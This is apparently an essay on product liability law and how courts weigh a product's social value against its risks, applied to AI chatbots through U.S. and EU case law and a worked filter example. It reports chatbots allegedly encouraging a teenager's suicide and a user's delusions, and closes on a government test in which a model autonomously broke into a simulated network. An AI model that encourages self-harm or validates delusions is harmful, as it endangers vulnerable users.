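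California uses a narrower version. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground jumped clear when it seemed about to tip over, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers, seat belts and a roll bar. The state's Supreme Court held that an injured person can win under the consumer expectations test. He can also win by showing that the design caused his injury, unless the maker proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers. In the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), the court restated this balance as the gravity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. To apply it in *Barker*, the judges needed to know what a loader would lose by having outriggers, but not how much loaders contribute to the building trade.

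The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) on products liability (1998) puts the burden back on the injured person. Under section 2(b), she generally has to show that there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer design the maker could have used at acceptable cost. Usefulness then matters mainly in judging the alternative, since a design that ruins the product is not a reasonable one. The official comments let a court consider production costs, durability, appearance and the range of choice left to consumers. They rule out two other considerations, the effect of liability on the company's earnings and its effect on employment in the industry. So a court that follows them should disregard an AI company's plea that damages would frighten off its investors. (David Owen, a leading scholar of product liability, has criticized courts for weighing the whole product instead of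 the proposed change.)

The product's general usefulness matters again when nobody can suggest a safer design. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a young man dived into an above-ground swimming pool, his hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and he hit his head. His expert knew of no above-ground pool without a vinyl bottom. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a jury could still find the pool defective, because some products are so dangerous and of so little use that their makers should bear the cost of the injuries. It added that courts should treat a luxury differently from a product that fills a critical need and can be designed in only one way. The Munich court similarly distinguished essential search engines from merely convenient AI Overviews.

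New Jersey's legislature narrowed the decision in 1987. If no practical alternative design exists, a court may now impose liability only for a product that is egregiously unsafe and has little or no usefulness. The product must also pose a danger that ordinary users wouldn't know about or that threatens other people. The Restatement (Third) has a comparable exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, and its example is a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets fast enough to injure children.

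A general-purpose chatbot will almost never fall under these exceptions, because it is useful for something. An app that only imitates the voices of people who haven't consented might well. If a larger assistant includes the same voice feature, a court that looks at the whole product may allow the feature because of the assistant's thousands of good uses. It would be strange if a company could make a bad tool lawful by selling it with a good one. Courts can avoid this by assessing the feature separately, as German judges did with RapidShare.

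### Why medicines get lenient treatment

Medicines are the best precedent for a company that wants its product's value to reduce its liability. Comment k to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) covers products that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Its main example is the rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm, but doctors gave it to people who would otherwise die horribly. Such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. The comment applies the same rule to some new drugs whose safety nobody has had time to establish, if experience so far justifies selling them.

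California took this further in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), a case about DES, a drug that pregnant women had taken to prevent miscarriage and that allegedly injured their daughters. The state's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability to the design of any prescription drug. It feared that companies would abandon research or hold back drugs that were ready for sale. The court had some evidence for this. The price of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had gone from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into an insurance reserve. (Congress dealt with childhood vaccines in a separate statute.)

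Even so, drug companies in California remained liable for negligent design, inadequate warnings and badly made batches. The court said it treated a drug differently from the loader in *Barker* because a loader makes work easier, while a drug may be necessary to relieve suffering or keep somebody alive. Most of what people do with a chatbot is closer to the loader's purpose than to the drug's.

Section 6(c) of the Restatement (Third) is even more lenient. A drug's design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits wouldn't prescribe it for any class of patients. Suppose a drug is the best treatment for 1,000 people with a rare disease and a bad choice for 99,000 people with a common one, who could take a safer drug. Under section 6(c) the drug is not defective, because the rule relies on doctors to keep it away from the 99,000. The Nebraska Supreme Court rejected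 the rule in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000), finding no support for it in earlier cases.

Section 6(c) makes little sense without a doctor to decide who gets the product. A chatbot persona that comforts isolated adults but makes some teenagers worse would pass the test because one class of users benefits, even though nobody would be keeping the teenagers away from it. Age checks could do part of the doctor's job, so a company that declines to install them has a poor claim to the rule. The maker of an AI tool that radiologists use to read scans has a better claim, because a doctor is still involved.

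Prior approval is mostly missing as well. Before a drug goes on sale in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily requires at least two adequate and well-controlled studies. These are typically phase III trials, which involve several hundred to several thousand people and last one to four years. A general-purpose chatbot reaches the public without anything comparable. (An AI system that a regulator has cleared as a medical device is in a different position.)

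The analogy with unavoidable side effects is more promising. Every language model sometimes produces false statements, and nobody knows how to stop this completely. Comment k's reasoning seems to fit errors that remain after a company has used the known remedies and warned its users. It doesn't fit dangers that more training could have removed. The improvement OpenAI reported in sensitive conversations suggests that many of ChatGPT's earlier failures there were avoidable.

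The remaining concern, that liability would drive useful products off the market, raises a factual question. The *Brown* court could point to a vaccine maker that had left the market, citing its exposure to lawsuits. OpenAI, by contrast, has continued to launch products while facing a growing number of suits. According to a photo caption in Bernard and Hendrix's article, it began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents, on October 1, 2026. This is weak evidence that liability does not harm innovation, since the company may expect to win. But a company that says liability would force it to withdraw a product should provide better evidence than its own prediction.

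### Gilead and the duty to release something safer

California's Supreme Court addressed medicines again on August 3, 2026, in a case about the drugmaker Gilead. Gilead sold TDF, an HIV drug the FDA had approved in 2001, and was investigating TAF as a possible replacement. In a two-week trial, twenty people took TAF and ten took TDF. The patients who later sued say the trial confirmed that TAF worked as well at a much lower dose, with less risk to kidneys, bones and teeth. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015. The patients accused it of waiting until TDF's patent was about to expire. Gilead replied that the early results hadn't shown TAF to be better.

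About 24,000 patients sued Gilead, Stempel reported for Reuters. They conceded that TDF was not defective but claimed that Gilead had been negligent in not selling them a safer drug sooner. The court rejected the claim six to one, according to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules*.

The majority doubted that a company could ever be negligent toward people injured by a nondefective drug, but it decided the case on a narrower ground. California judges may exempt a whole category of conduct from the general duty of care, and the factors they consider include "consequences to the community". So a judge can remove the duty because of an activity's social value, before any jury considers how careful the company was.

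The court thought the proposed duty could damage public health. Companies might spend money slightly improving existing drugs instead of looking for treatments for diseases that have none. They might also stop running early studies of backup drugs, because a promising result could become evidence against them. Justice Evans, who dissented, thought the threat of liability was needed because a patent weakens a company's incentive to replace its own product. The majority answered that drugmakers already gain customers and protect their reputations by selling safer drugs, and that Congress had settled what patents should be worth.

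The worry about evidence applies to AI. If a laboratory tests a more cautious version of its model and decides not to release it, a plaintiff could later cite the test results in a complaint, and a company worried about this might run fewer tests. The judges also noted that the patients' theory could apply in other industries, for example to a car company that had not yet installed automatic braking, though they did not decide those cases.

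Much of the court's reasoning, however, depended on how drugs reach the market. By the FDA's averages, about a third of the drugs in phase II trials go on to phase III, and 25 to 30% of those succeed, so a drug entering phase II has only an 8 to 10% chance of getting through both phases. Gilead estimated that finishing TAF's development would cost about $100 million. TAF would then have needed FDA approval, and doctors would have had to choose it. An AI company can often test a new safeguard on simulated conversations first, and it generally needs nobody's permission to deploy it. *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, a note by the law firm Gibson Dunn, also observes that the court's reasoning depends heavily on the fact that TAF was unapproved and had not been tested on a large scale.

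Most plaintiffs in the chatbot cases also do not need the theory that failed. They claim that the product itself was defective or badly designed, and the California Supreme Court said it was leaving traditional negligent design claims unchanged.

### The EU's test of expected safety

The EU's new directive on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including software that people use online. (The AI Act contains no rules on compensation, as Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025) points out in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*.) But the directive's preamble excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a case under the old directive, the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective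 product merely because it had printed bad health advice, which was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that a harmful answer is information too, and courts will have to decide whether that holds when the software composes the answer itself.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after sale and the needs of the people it is meant for. The article's list of circumstances doesn't include usefulness, but it isn't exhaustive.

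Foreseeable use is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell argues that rules based on intended purpose don't fit a model that can perform tasks nobody anticipated. Her argument concerns the AI Act, but she expects consequences for liability too. When a product has hundreds of millions of users, even rare uses occur often enough for the company to learn about them, which weakens any claim that it can't be responsible for uses it never imagined. OpenAI publishes estimates of how many of its users talk about suicide, so it can hardly call those conversations unforeseeable.

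English judges have disagreed over whether usefulness belongs in the test for a defective product. Their cases arose under the British statute that implemented the old 1985 directive, which used a similar standard of expected safety. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when the authority could not screen the blood for the virus. The judge found the infected blood defective despite the great social value of donated blood. He refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the infection, and he treated the benefit to society as relevant only to whether a fully informed public accepted the risk.

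Two later cases about artificial hips moved away from this. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the steel stem of a man's implant broke about three years after his operation. The judge held that a court may balance a product's risks against its benefits, because it would otherwise struggle to assess a medicine with known side effects. He found no defect. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), more than 300 patients sued over hips whose metal parts rubbed together and shed debris. The judge agreed that a court could consider a product's benefits and whether the risk was avoidable. She found that the patients had not proved an abnormal risk of early failure compared with other hips.

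In both later cases, the patient who stood to gain from the new hip also bore the risk, so neither judge had to decide whether the benefit to hip patients in general could reduce the safety owed to a bystander. An AI company in the EU can argue from *Wilkes*, but English decisions don't bind courts there.

In the EU Court of Justice, a product's high value has counted against its manufacturer. *Boston Scientific* (2015) concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from product groups in which the company had found a potential fault, though nobody had shown that the devices at issue were faulty. The court held that patients are entitled to expect a very high level of safety from such devices because of what the devices do and how vulnerable their users are. If a group of devices has an abnormal potential for damage, a court may treat every device in it as defective. The preamble to the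 new directive adopts this reasoning for life-sustaining medical devices.

A pacemaker is valuable because somebody's life depends on it, which is also why it must not fail. The same would be true of an AI system that hospitals use to detect sepsis, or a chatbot that a company promotes to people in a mental health crisis. A company's evidence that people depend on its product would also help show that they were entitled to expect more safety from it. An AI company that claims social value because its product replaces scarce professional help should expect this argument.

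The directive also excuses a company if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the company's control, although member states may restrict this defence. It is narrower than comment k, which can excuse American drugmakers for a danger they know about but can't remove. The blood authority's defence failed because it knew about the hepatitis risk, even though it couldn't tell which bags were infected. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not use the defence for its model's false statements, which everyone in the industry knows about. A company that keeps updating its chatbot also keeps control of it, so it may be judged on knowledge that emerged long after the launch.

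### What American courts have done with chatbots

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had allegedly fallen in love with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed against the company and Google, which had supplied it with technology. She rejected only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

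The judge treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes this as extending the reasoning in federal litigation over social media addiction, where a judge examined each feature separately. Other courts have been less receptive. National Law Review cites a 2023 California decision that dismissed a design claim against Facebook's owner because Facebook was more like a service than a product.

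On negligence, the judge found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the chatbot, and that they were in a position to control that risk. The judge did not appear to weigh the chatbot's usefulness in making that finding. The defendants came closest to raising usefulness when they argued, on free speech grounds, that users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. That is a claim about a benefit to people other than the victim. The judge allowed the defendants to assert their users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

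Goldman, a law professor, attacks most of this in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks that words strung together are obviously speech, and that the line between an app and its content is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. His objection is fair for some claims, since a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user is both a design choice and a quality of what it writes. But an age check works the same way whatever the characters talk about. Goldman argued that the Constitution forbids the government to require such checks online, but in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites, so his argument no longer holds as a general rule.

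Goldman's discussion of Google bears more directly on social value. The judge accepted, for now, that Google could be liable as a component maker. Goldman warns that if every company that supplies a model is liable for what others build with it, suppliers may keep their models to themselves, and the public would lose the products outside developers would have built. That would be a real loss, but the ruling was narrower than he fears because it relied on allegations that Google was closely involved in building this particular app.

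Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and several similar suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). If the settlement is completed, the court in *Garcia* will not decide how much a chatbot's usefulness weighs against its dangers.

The suits against OpenAI may lead a court to decide the question. The California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped *Raine* with at least eight other suits on February 3, 2026. The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* makes strict liability and negligence claims, each covering both the design and the warnings. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

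If the court applies the consumer expectations test, ChatGPT's value to everyone else would not count. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited that test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be, and OpenAI could argue that nobody has such experience of language models. If the court agreed, it would apply the risk-benefit test from *Barker*. Usefulness counts under that test, but OpenAI would have to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. Florida law is worse for OpenAI, because the state's Supreme Court chose the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to require proof of an alternative design.

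Under *Barker*, OpenAI would also have to defend the particular features that the family blames. It could not defend them by citing ChatGPT's help with homework and spreadsheets if ChatGPT could give the same help without those features. Suppose the family blames a memory feature that lets the chatbot recall a user's private troubles from one day to the next. The relevant benefit is whatever users would lose if the memory left out such troubles, or if the chatbot stopped using them once a conversation turned to suicide.

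National Law Review notes that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a given answer, so a plaintiff may be unable to identify the defective programming or say how it should have been written. But a safer design can also be a different training method or a second program that checks the conversation. A court can compare how the system behaves with and without the safeguard, even if no one can explain what happens inside the model. Mukherjee and Chang propose something similar for negligence, with the system's safety architecture serving as evidence of how much care its makers took.

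OpenAI has published one comparison of this kind, for the update that improved ChatGPT's answers about self-harm and suicide. Whether a jury may hear about a later improvement depends on the court. California has allowed such evidence in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The federal rules generally exclude it as proof of a defect, though they allow it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. (Under the EU directive, a better version released later can't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.)

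The difference could matter soon. One of the coordinated California suits concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son is said to have killed her and then himself after ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge declined to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a separate suit over the same deaths. Two juries could therefore hear claims about these deaths, but only one would be allowed to treat OpenAI's later improvements to ChatGPT as proof that the earlier design was defective.

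## Weigh the single precaution, with numbers

Once a court has settled which benefits it may count, it still has to compare them with the harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi proposed in 2020 to add to the Hand formula a term U for the "economic and social utility derived from AI innovation". A developer would then be negligent only if

P × L > B + U.

They say some common-law courts already in effect add the extra term U when they consider the social utility of the defendant's conduct without writing out a formula. They also want lawmakers to consider the same gains when setting any standard of strict liability.

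Their main reason is the worry that uncertainty about liability will hold back AI's benefits. Some AI systems fail in unexpected ways. In one experiment they cite, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Developers can't easily predict how courts will treat such failures. They think making developers strictly liable for everything would stifle innovation. The formula covers only foreseeable harm, and their guarantee funds would pay for much of the rest.

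But adding U probably wouldn't make the law more predictable. Erdélyi and Erdélyi concede that somebody would first have to develop methods for measuring AI's gains and dividing them among innovators, producers and distributors. Until then, a developer who can't estimate P × L would have a second unknown, U. The formula would give developers certainty only if U were so large that they won every case.

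### One filter and 100 million users

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users and is worth $1 billion a year to them and everyone else who benefits. The company could add a filter that withholds answers likely to help someone hurt themselves or others. The filter costs $5 million a year to run. It also blocks some harmless questions, from nurses asking about maximum doses or novelists asking about poisons, and those lost answers are worth $15 million. The filter prevents $40 million of expected harm.

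If B includes the lost answers, the ordinary formula requires the filter, because 40 is more than 20. If the chatbot's total value is also added, the right-hand side becomes 5 + 15 + 1,000 = 1,020, and the company may leave the filter out. It may also leave out any other precaution that prevents less than $1,000 million of harm, even one that costs nothing and blocks no answers. For example, if the chatbot gave out a suicide helpline number with a wrong digit, the company would have no duty to correct it.

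The company could also use the same $1,000 million again for the next precaution. If ten safeguards like the filter would together prevent $400 million of harm at a cost of $200 million, the company would not have to adopt any of them under the formula.

It is a mistake to count the chatbot's whole value against the filter, because almost all of that value remains with the filter in place. People get $1,000 million of benefit without the filter and $985 million with it. The $985 million is there in both cases, so it can't be a reason for choosing one over the other.

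Erdélyi and Erdélyi might reply that they never meant to credit one developer with all the gains from its product, since they talk of allocating them. A smaller U is less extreme but no more sensible, because the result then depends on the developer's share even though the filter is the same. If the share is 1%, U is 10 and the formula requires the filter, because 40 is more than 30. If the share is 3%, U is 30 and the formula does not require it, because 40 is less than 50.

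The repair is to count only the forgone benefit of the precaution in question. The law should require a precaution when

harm prevented > cost of the precaution + forgone benefit.

B + U is correct if U means the benefit lost by taking the precaution and B does not already include that loss. This reading also fits *Watt* and *Tomlinson* better, because in each case the precaution would have put the relevant benefit at risk.

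### Losses that fall on other people

The forgone benefit includes losses that don't appear in the company's accounts. Suppose the $15 million of lost answers consists of $4 million in lost profit for the company, $9 million that users would have gained beyond what they paid, and $2 million in benefits to people who don't use the chatbot, such as the nurses' patients. Once the $5 million running cost is added, the precaution costs the company $9 million and society as a whole $20 million.

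This makes no difference for the filter above. But suppose a cruder filter has the same total cost, including $9 million to the company, and prevents only $12 million of harm. A judge who counted only the company's expenses would require the filter, and society would be $8 million worse off. This error is easy to make with Mukherjee and Chang's version of the formula, in which B is the cost and effort of the safeguards. So Erdélyi and Erdélyi are right that the calculation should include benefits to the public, and a company may rely on those benefits even though they are not its own.

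A court should also subtract any harm a precaution causes from the harm it prevents. The filter, for example, might refuse to help someone whose friend has taken an overdose. Under the model jury instructions in New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), jurors compare the safety benefits of a proposed change with its disadvantages, "including any diminished usefulness or diminished safety". Under the accompanying notes, a change that makes the product more dangerous overall is not a reasonable alternative, even if it would have prevented the injury in the case.

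This matters because a court sees only the victim whom the precaution would have saved. In *Mikolajczyk v. Ford* (2008), a drunk driver hit a man's car from behind. The man's seat gave way, and his head struck the back seat. His widow said that the seat was defective. As Twerski and Henderson (2009) recount in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, Ford and Mazda replied that a yielding seat may be safer for other drivers in other kinds of crash, and that this one might even have protected the passenger in the back. An AI company should be able to make the same argument about a filter if it has the evidence.

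### When social value defeats a precaution

Suppose the company has installed the filter and an injured user argues that it should also have stopped answering questions about health. Stopping would prevent a further $30 million of harm, mostly from bad advice, but people would lose useful answers worth $300 million. The company should win easily because its health answers are so valuable.

A court should weigh the precautions one at a time, asking what each adds to the ones before it. If the company presents the two as a single package, the package prevents $70 million of harm and costs $320 million, so it seems that the company may do nothing, even though the filter alone is worth having. A claimant can also use a package to justify a precaution that isn't worth its cost. Suppose a second check on each answer would cost $15 million and prevent only $5 million of harm. Combined with the filter,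 it looks worthwhile, since the pair prevents $45 million of harm for $35 million.

### Doing the sum with poor figures

No judge will get figures as neat as these. Green (1995), in *The Schizophrenia of Risk-Benefit Analysis in Design Defect Litigation*, asks how anyone can put a price on the screech of a reversing alarm or a severe brain injury. He notes that Learned Hand later called his own formula "illusory" because the data are so hard to get.

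Economists put a price on the risk of death, usually by looking at how much money people accept for bearing it. Green reports the economist Kip Viscusi's finding that American workers received about $500 a year extra for an added 1 in 10,000 risk of dying that year. Ten thousand such workers would together receive an extra $5 million, and one of them would be expected to die from the added risk, so the implied value of preventing a death is $5 million. At that value, the $40 million of harm in the example could be eight deaths a year.

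Viscusi's wider survey gave a range of $3 million to $7 million per life. Preventing eight deaths is then worth between $24 million and $56 million, which is more than the filter's $20 million cost even at the low end. (The figures are from the early 1990s, and inflation alone has roughly doubled them since.) The estimate of the lost answers can also be rough, because the filter stops being worthwhile only if they are worth more than $35 million, over twice the estimate. A judge therefore doesn't need to know whether they are worth $12 million or $18 million. If the answer does change within the plausible range, it matters a good deal who has to prove the number, and usually only the company can count how many harmless questions its filter blocks.

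To decide whether the company should have installed the filter, a court has to weigh the eight deaths against the lost answers, even though some people will find that repugnant. If the court refuses to use numbers, its comparison is harder to check.

### Why more users can mean a heavier duty

In the filter example, the more people use the chatbot, the stronger the company's obligation to run the filter. Assume that the harm prevented and the useful answers lost both grow in proportion to the number of users, while the filter costs $5 million a year to run however many people use the chatbot. For every million users, the filter prevents $0.4 million of harm and loses $0.15 million of useful answers, a net gain of $0.25 million. That gain covers the running cost once the chatbot has 20 million users.

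| Users | Harm prevented ($ million) | Running cost ($ million) | Lost answers ($ million) | Is the filter worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | No |
| 20 million | 8 | 5 | 3 | Breaks even |
| 100 million | 40 | 5 | 15 | Yes, by 20 |
| 900 million | 360 | 5 | 135 | Yes, by 220 |

A start-up with 10 million users could reasonably leave the filter out, and a company the size of OpenAI could not. Adding total value to the formula gives nearly the opposite result, because the largest company would have the strongest excuse for leaving the filter out even though it has the most harm to prevent. At $10 of value per user, U is $100 million for the start-up and $9 billion for the company with 900 million users.

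The result depends on the assumption that the running cost is fixed. That is plausible for designing and testing a filter, which a company does once for all users. It is less plausible for computing, since each additional conversation needs checking, and it is wrong for human reviewers. If the running cost also grew with use, the filter would be worthwhile at any size at $0.05 million per million users, but never at $0.30 million. Investigating twice as many web pages takes about twice as much work, which is partly why the German courts could treat the huge volume of pages as a reason to excuse search engines from checking them.

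Growth also doesn't justify a filter that destroys more value than it protects. If the lost answers were worth $0.45 million per million users, each new user would add to the filter's net loss. And harm may not grow in proportion to use. A chatbot that starts with software engineers and spreads to teenagers may cause much more harm per user, which would strengthen the case for the filter.

### Owen's argument for weighing the change

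This argument arose in the law of design defects decades before chatbots. Owen (1997), in *Toward a Proper Test for Design Defectiveness*, argued that courts should "micro-balance" the costs and benefits of a design change. In a passage that the New Jersey Courts quote in their notes, he says the basic issue is whether the maker was right, on balance, to leave out the particular feature that the injured person proposes.

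Owen was criticizing how judges describe the test. His companion article, *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, reports a national survey of recent appellate decisions. The courts generally spoke of weighing the product's risks against its utility, which sounds like an instruction to compare all of a product's harm with all of its good. Owen calls that test incorrect and adds that juries ordinarily decide the narrower question anyway. In *Design defects*, Owen (2008) states the risk-utility test as whether the safety benefits of designing away a foreseeable danger exceed the resulting costs.

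If juries mostly get it right, the loose wording may well be harmless in a case about a lawnmower, because a lawnmower's social value is unlikely to sway them. The wording matters more for a general-purpose chatbot. In the example, the chatbot's total value is more than sixty times the benefit that the filter destroys, so a jury that weighs the total value instead of the lost benefit will make a serious error.

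Green imagines a completely effective vaccine against AIDS that gives one person in a million a rash for a week. The maker could prevent the rash by changing an inert ingredient in the coating, at no extra cost and without making the vaccine less effective. Green says the vaccine is defective despite its enormous social utility, because the maker could have provided all of that utility without the rash. The choice of coating doesn't depend on how trivial the rash is or on the millions of lives the vaccine would save.

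Green applies the same reasoning to a real case, *Thibault v. Sears, Roebuck* (1978), in which a man fell while mowing a slope and his foot went under the mower. The man argued that the mower should have had a rear guard. If a guard made the mower clumsier in tight corners, Green would count that against the guard. But he calls the mower's overall utility "irrelevant to the analysis", although the New Hampshire court had listed social utility among its considerations.

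Under Owen's approach, a company is not liable just because someone can think of a slightly better design. According to the New Jersey notes, several designs of a product may all be reasonably safe. A company whose filter prevents $38 million of harm should not be held liable merely because a rival filter would have prevented $40 million at the same cost.

### When the value of the whole product matters

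The main reply to Owen is that some products shouldn't be on sale at all, and a court that looks only at single changes would never notice. Suppose a companion app is worth $60 million a year to its users but causes $90 million a year of harm, even after its maker has taken every precaution that passes the test. Each remaining safeguard would cost more than it saves, so the design has no defect under Owen's approach, even though people would be $30 million a year better off without the app.

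When the precaution being considered is withdrawing the product, the product's total value is the right figure to use, because withdrawal destroys all of it. Green makes this point in a footnote, treating the absence of the product as the alternative design. The same is true when no safer version exists. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the products liability part of the Restatement (Third), give the example of alcoholic drinks. Removing the alcohol would make them safer for people who abuse them but useless to everyone else.

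So the two approaches are less opposed than they look. A small change sacrifices little benefit, ending all health answers sacrifices the whole value of those answers, and withdrawing the product sacrifices its whole value. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's U, taken as total value, is therefore correct only for withdrawal. Even then, showing that the chatbot is worth keeping does not excuse the company from installing the filter.

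American judges rarely consider whether a product should be withdrawn. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the Restatement, say that courts have never condemned a whole category of products, because judges think it would be an abuse of their power to decide what people may buy. The New Jersey swimming pool case came close, and the state's model instructions still include a whole-product test for unusual cases. Twerski and Henderson say they included the Restatement's exception for extremely dangerous and nearly useless products partly because critics pressed them to. By 2009 no court had used it to hold a product defective. Judge Guido Calabresi, dissenting in *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), thought it might apply to Black Talon bullets, which opened into sharp claws on impact. Iowa's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a trampoline in 2006.

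A legislator has no such inhibition, and a company's safety lead has to decide before every launch whether the product is worth releasing. Both need to know the product's total value minus the harm that precautions don't prevent.

The test for single precautions also doesn't cover how much of a product people should use. *The Law and Economics of Products Liability* (Hylton, 2013) shows that under ideal conditions the risk-utility test leads people to consume too much of the designs that pass it. Suppose a subscription costs $10 to provide, sells for $10, and carries $2 of hidden expected harm that no reasonable precaution would remove. A woman who values it at $11 will buy it, although its full cost is $12. If the maker had to pay for the harm, the price would rise to $12 and she wouldn't buy it.

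Hylton still thinks the test is probably better than the consumer expectations test, once he allows for the cost of lawsuits and the inefficiency of insuring people through product prices. But his argument weakens the idea that taking every worthwhile precaution is all society could want from a company. External benefits that nobody pays for can cause the opposite problem, too little use, though they are a better reason for a subsidy than for leaving out a filter.

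### Errors to look for

The most common error is likely to be counting the product's total value instead of the benefit lost by adding the precaution. A company's lawyers will say that hundreds of millions of people depend on the product, but the judge should ask how many of them would notice the filter. Claimants can make a similar mistake by counting all the harm the product causes instead of the harm the precaution would prevent. If the chatbot causes $150 million of harm a year and the filter would prevent $10 million of it, the judge should compare the filter's $20 million cost with the $10 million.

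Another error is to measure social value by revenue. Revenue can be far too low, because a free chatbot may earn nothing from people who get a great deal out of it. It can also be too high. If the filter drives away subscribers who pay $10 million a year, and they get the same answers from a competitor, the company loses $10 million a year while the public loses very little. But people who want to do harm may switch too, in which case the filter prevents less harm. Similarly, if the facts were available all over the internet, as OpenAI argues in its defense in the Florida case, withholding them would have prevented less harm, but honest users would also have lost less.

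Companies may also point to jobs, taxes and exports. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1986), a cigarette maker tried to count all three as benefits of smoking, and the judge excluded the evidence. Green explains why most economists would agree with the judge. Labor is a cost of making cigarettes, since the workers could be making something else. Taxes only transfer money from some people to others. Smoking also creates work for doctors and undertakers, which nobody counts as a benefit. The pleasure smokers get does count, and it is reflected in what they would be willing to pay.

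The value of exports is already in the price that foreign buyers pay, so adding it counts the same benefit twice. Double counting is easy to miss because each item sounds reasonable by itself. Suppose the company lists the filter's $5 million running cost and the $15 million of lost answers. It then adds $9 million in subscription fees that users would have paid for those answers, a $5 million price rise to cover the running cost, and an $8 million fall in its market value because investors expect lower profits. The last three items are the first two counted again from the subscriber's or shareholder's position, but they bring the total to $42 million. That is more than the $40 million of harm, so the filter seems wasteful. Claimants can also double count, for example by adding a victim's hospital bills to the insurance payment that covers them.

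Green also warns against comparing the cost of a safety feature with the price of the product. A feature that doubles the price may sound unreasonable, but if it prevents more harm than it costs, the product was only cheap because somebody else was paying for the injuries. (If the higher price drives away people who would have benefited, their loss does belong in the sum.)

Finally, both sides of the comparison have to cover the same people. A company could say that its filter costs $20 million a year, while the injured user's risk was one in a million. If a death is valued at $5 million, that user's expected harm was $5. But the filter would have protected all 100 million users and the people around them, so a court has to compare its cost with the expected harm to all of them.

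## Test whether the benefit survives when the danger is reduced

Testing a single precaution requires estimating the harm it would prevent and the benefit it would destroy. An engineer can estimate both for a lawnmower guard by testing the mower on grass. The estimates are harder to get for general-purpose AI because the benefit and the harm often come from the same capability, so a precaution that weakens one may weaken the other just as much.

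### Uses that nobody listed in advance

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may not foresee many of the tasks people will give a general-purpose model. So nobody can add up its benefits or harms before release by going through a list of uses. After release, the company can study how people use the model, but it may be tempted to report a single average.

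Suppose people send a model one billion requests a year, worth an average of 50 cents each, and 100 of those requests each lead to $3 million of harm. The benefits come to $500 million and the harm to $300 million, so the average request leaves society 20 cents better off. That average is a poor reason to leave the model as it is, because a precaution that blocked the 100 harmful requests, along with 100,000 harmless ones that look similar, would prevent all $300 million of harm. Even if each harmless request blocked were worth $100, the loss would be only $10 million.

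Averages can also hide that a product works badly for some people. Raman and colleagues mention models for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that are more accurate on lighter skin. They want model suppliers to disclose their customers, and companies that build products on a model to test how it performs for their own users. Their subject is fairness, but a judge weighing a precaution needs a similar breakdown, because the best precautions affect only the harmful uses.

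### The same skill in attack and defense

Cybersecurity shows the problem clearly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a test on a simulated company network. The institute had made this network more secure than an earlier one and had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI defines that rating partly by a model's ability to attack well-defended systems without human help.

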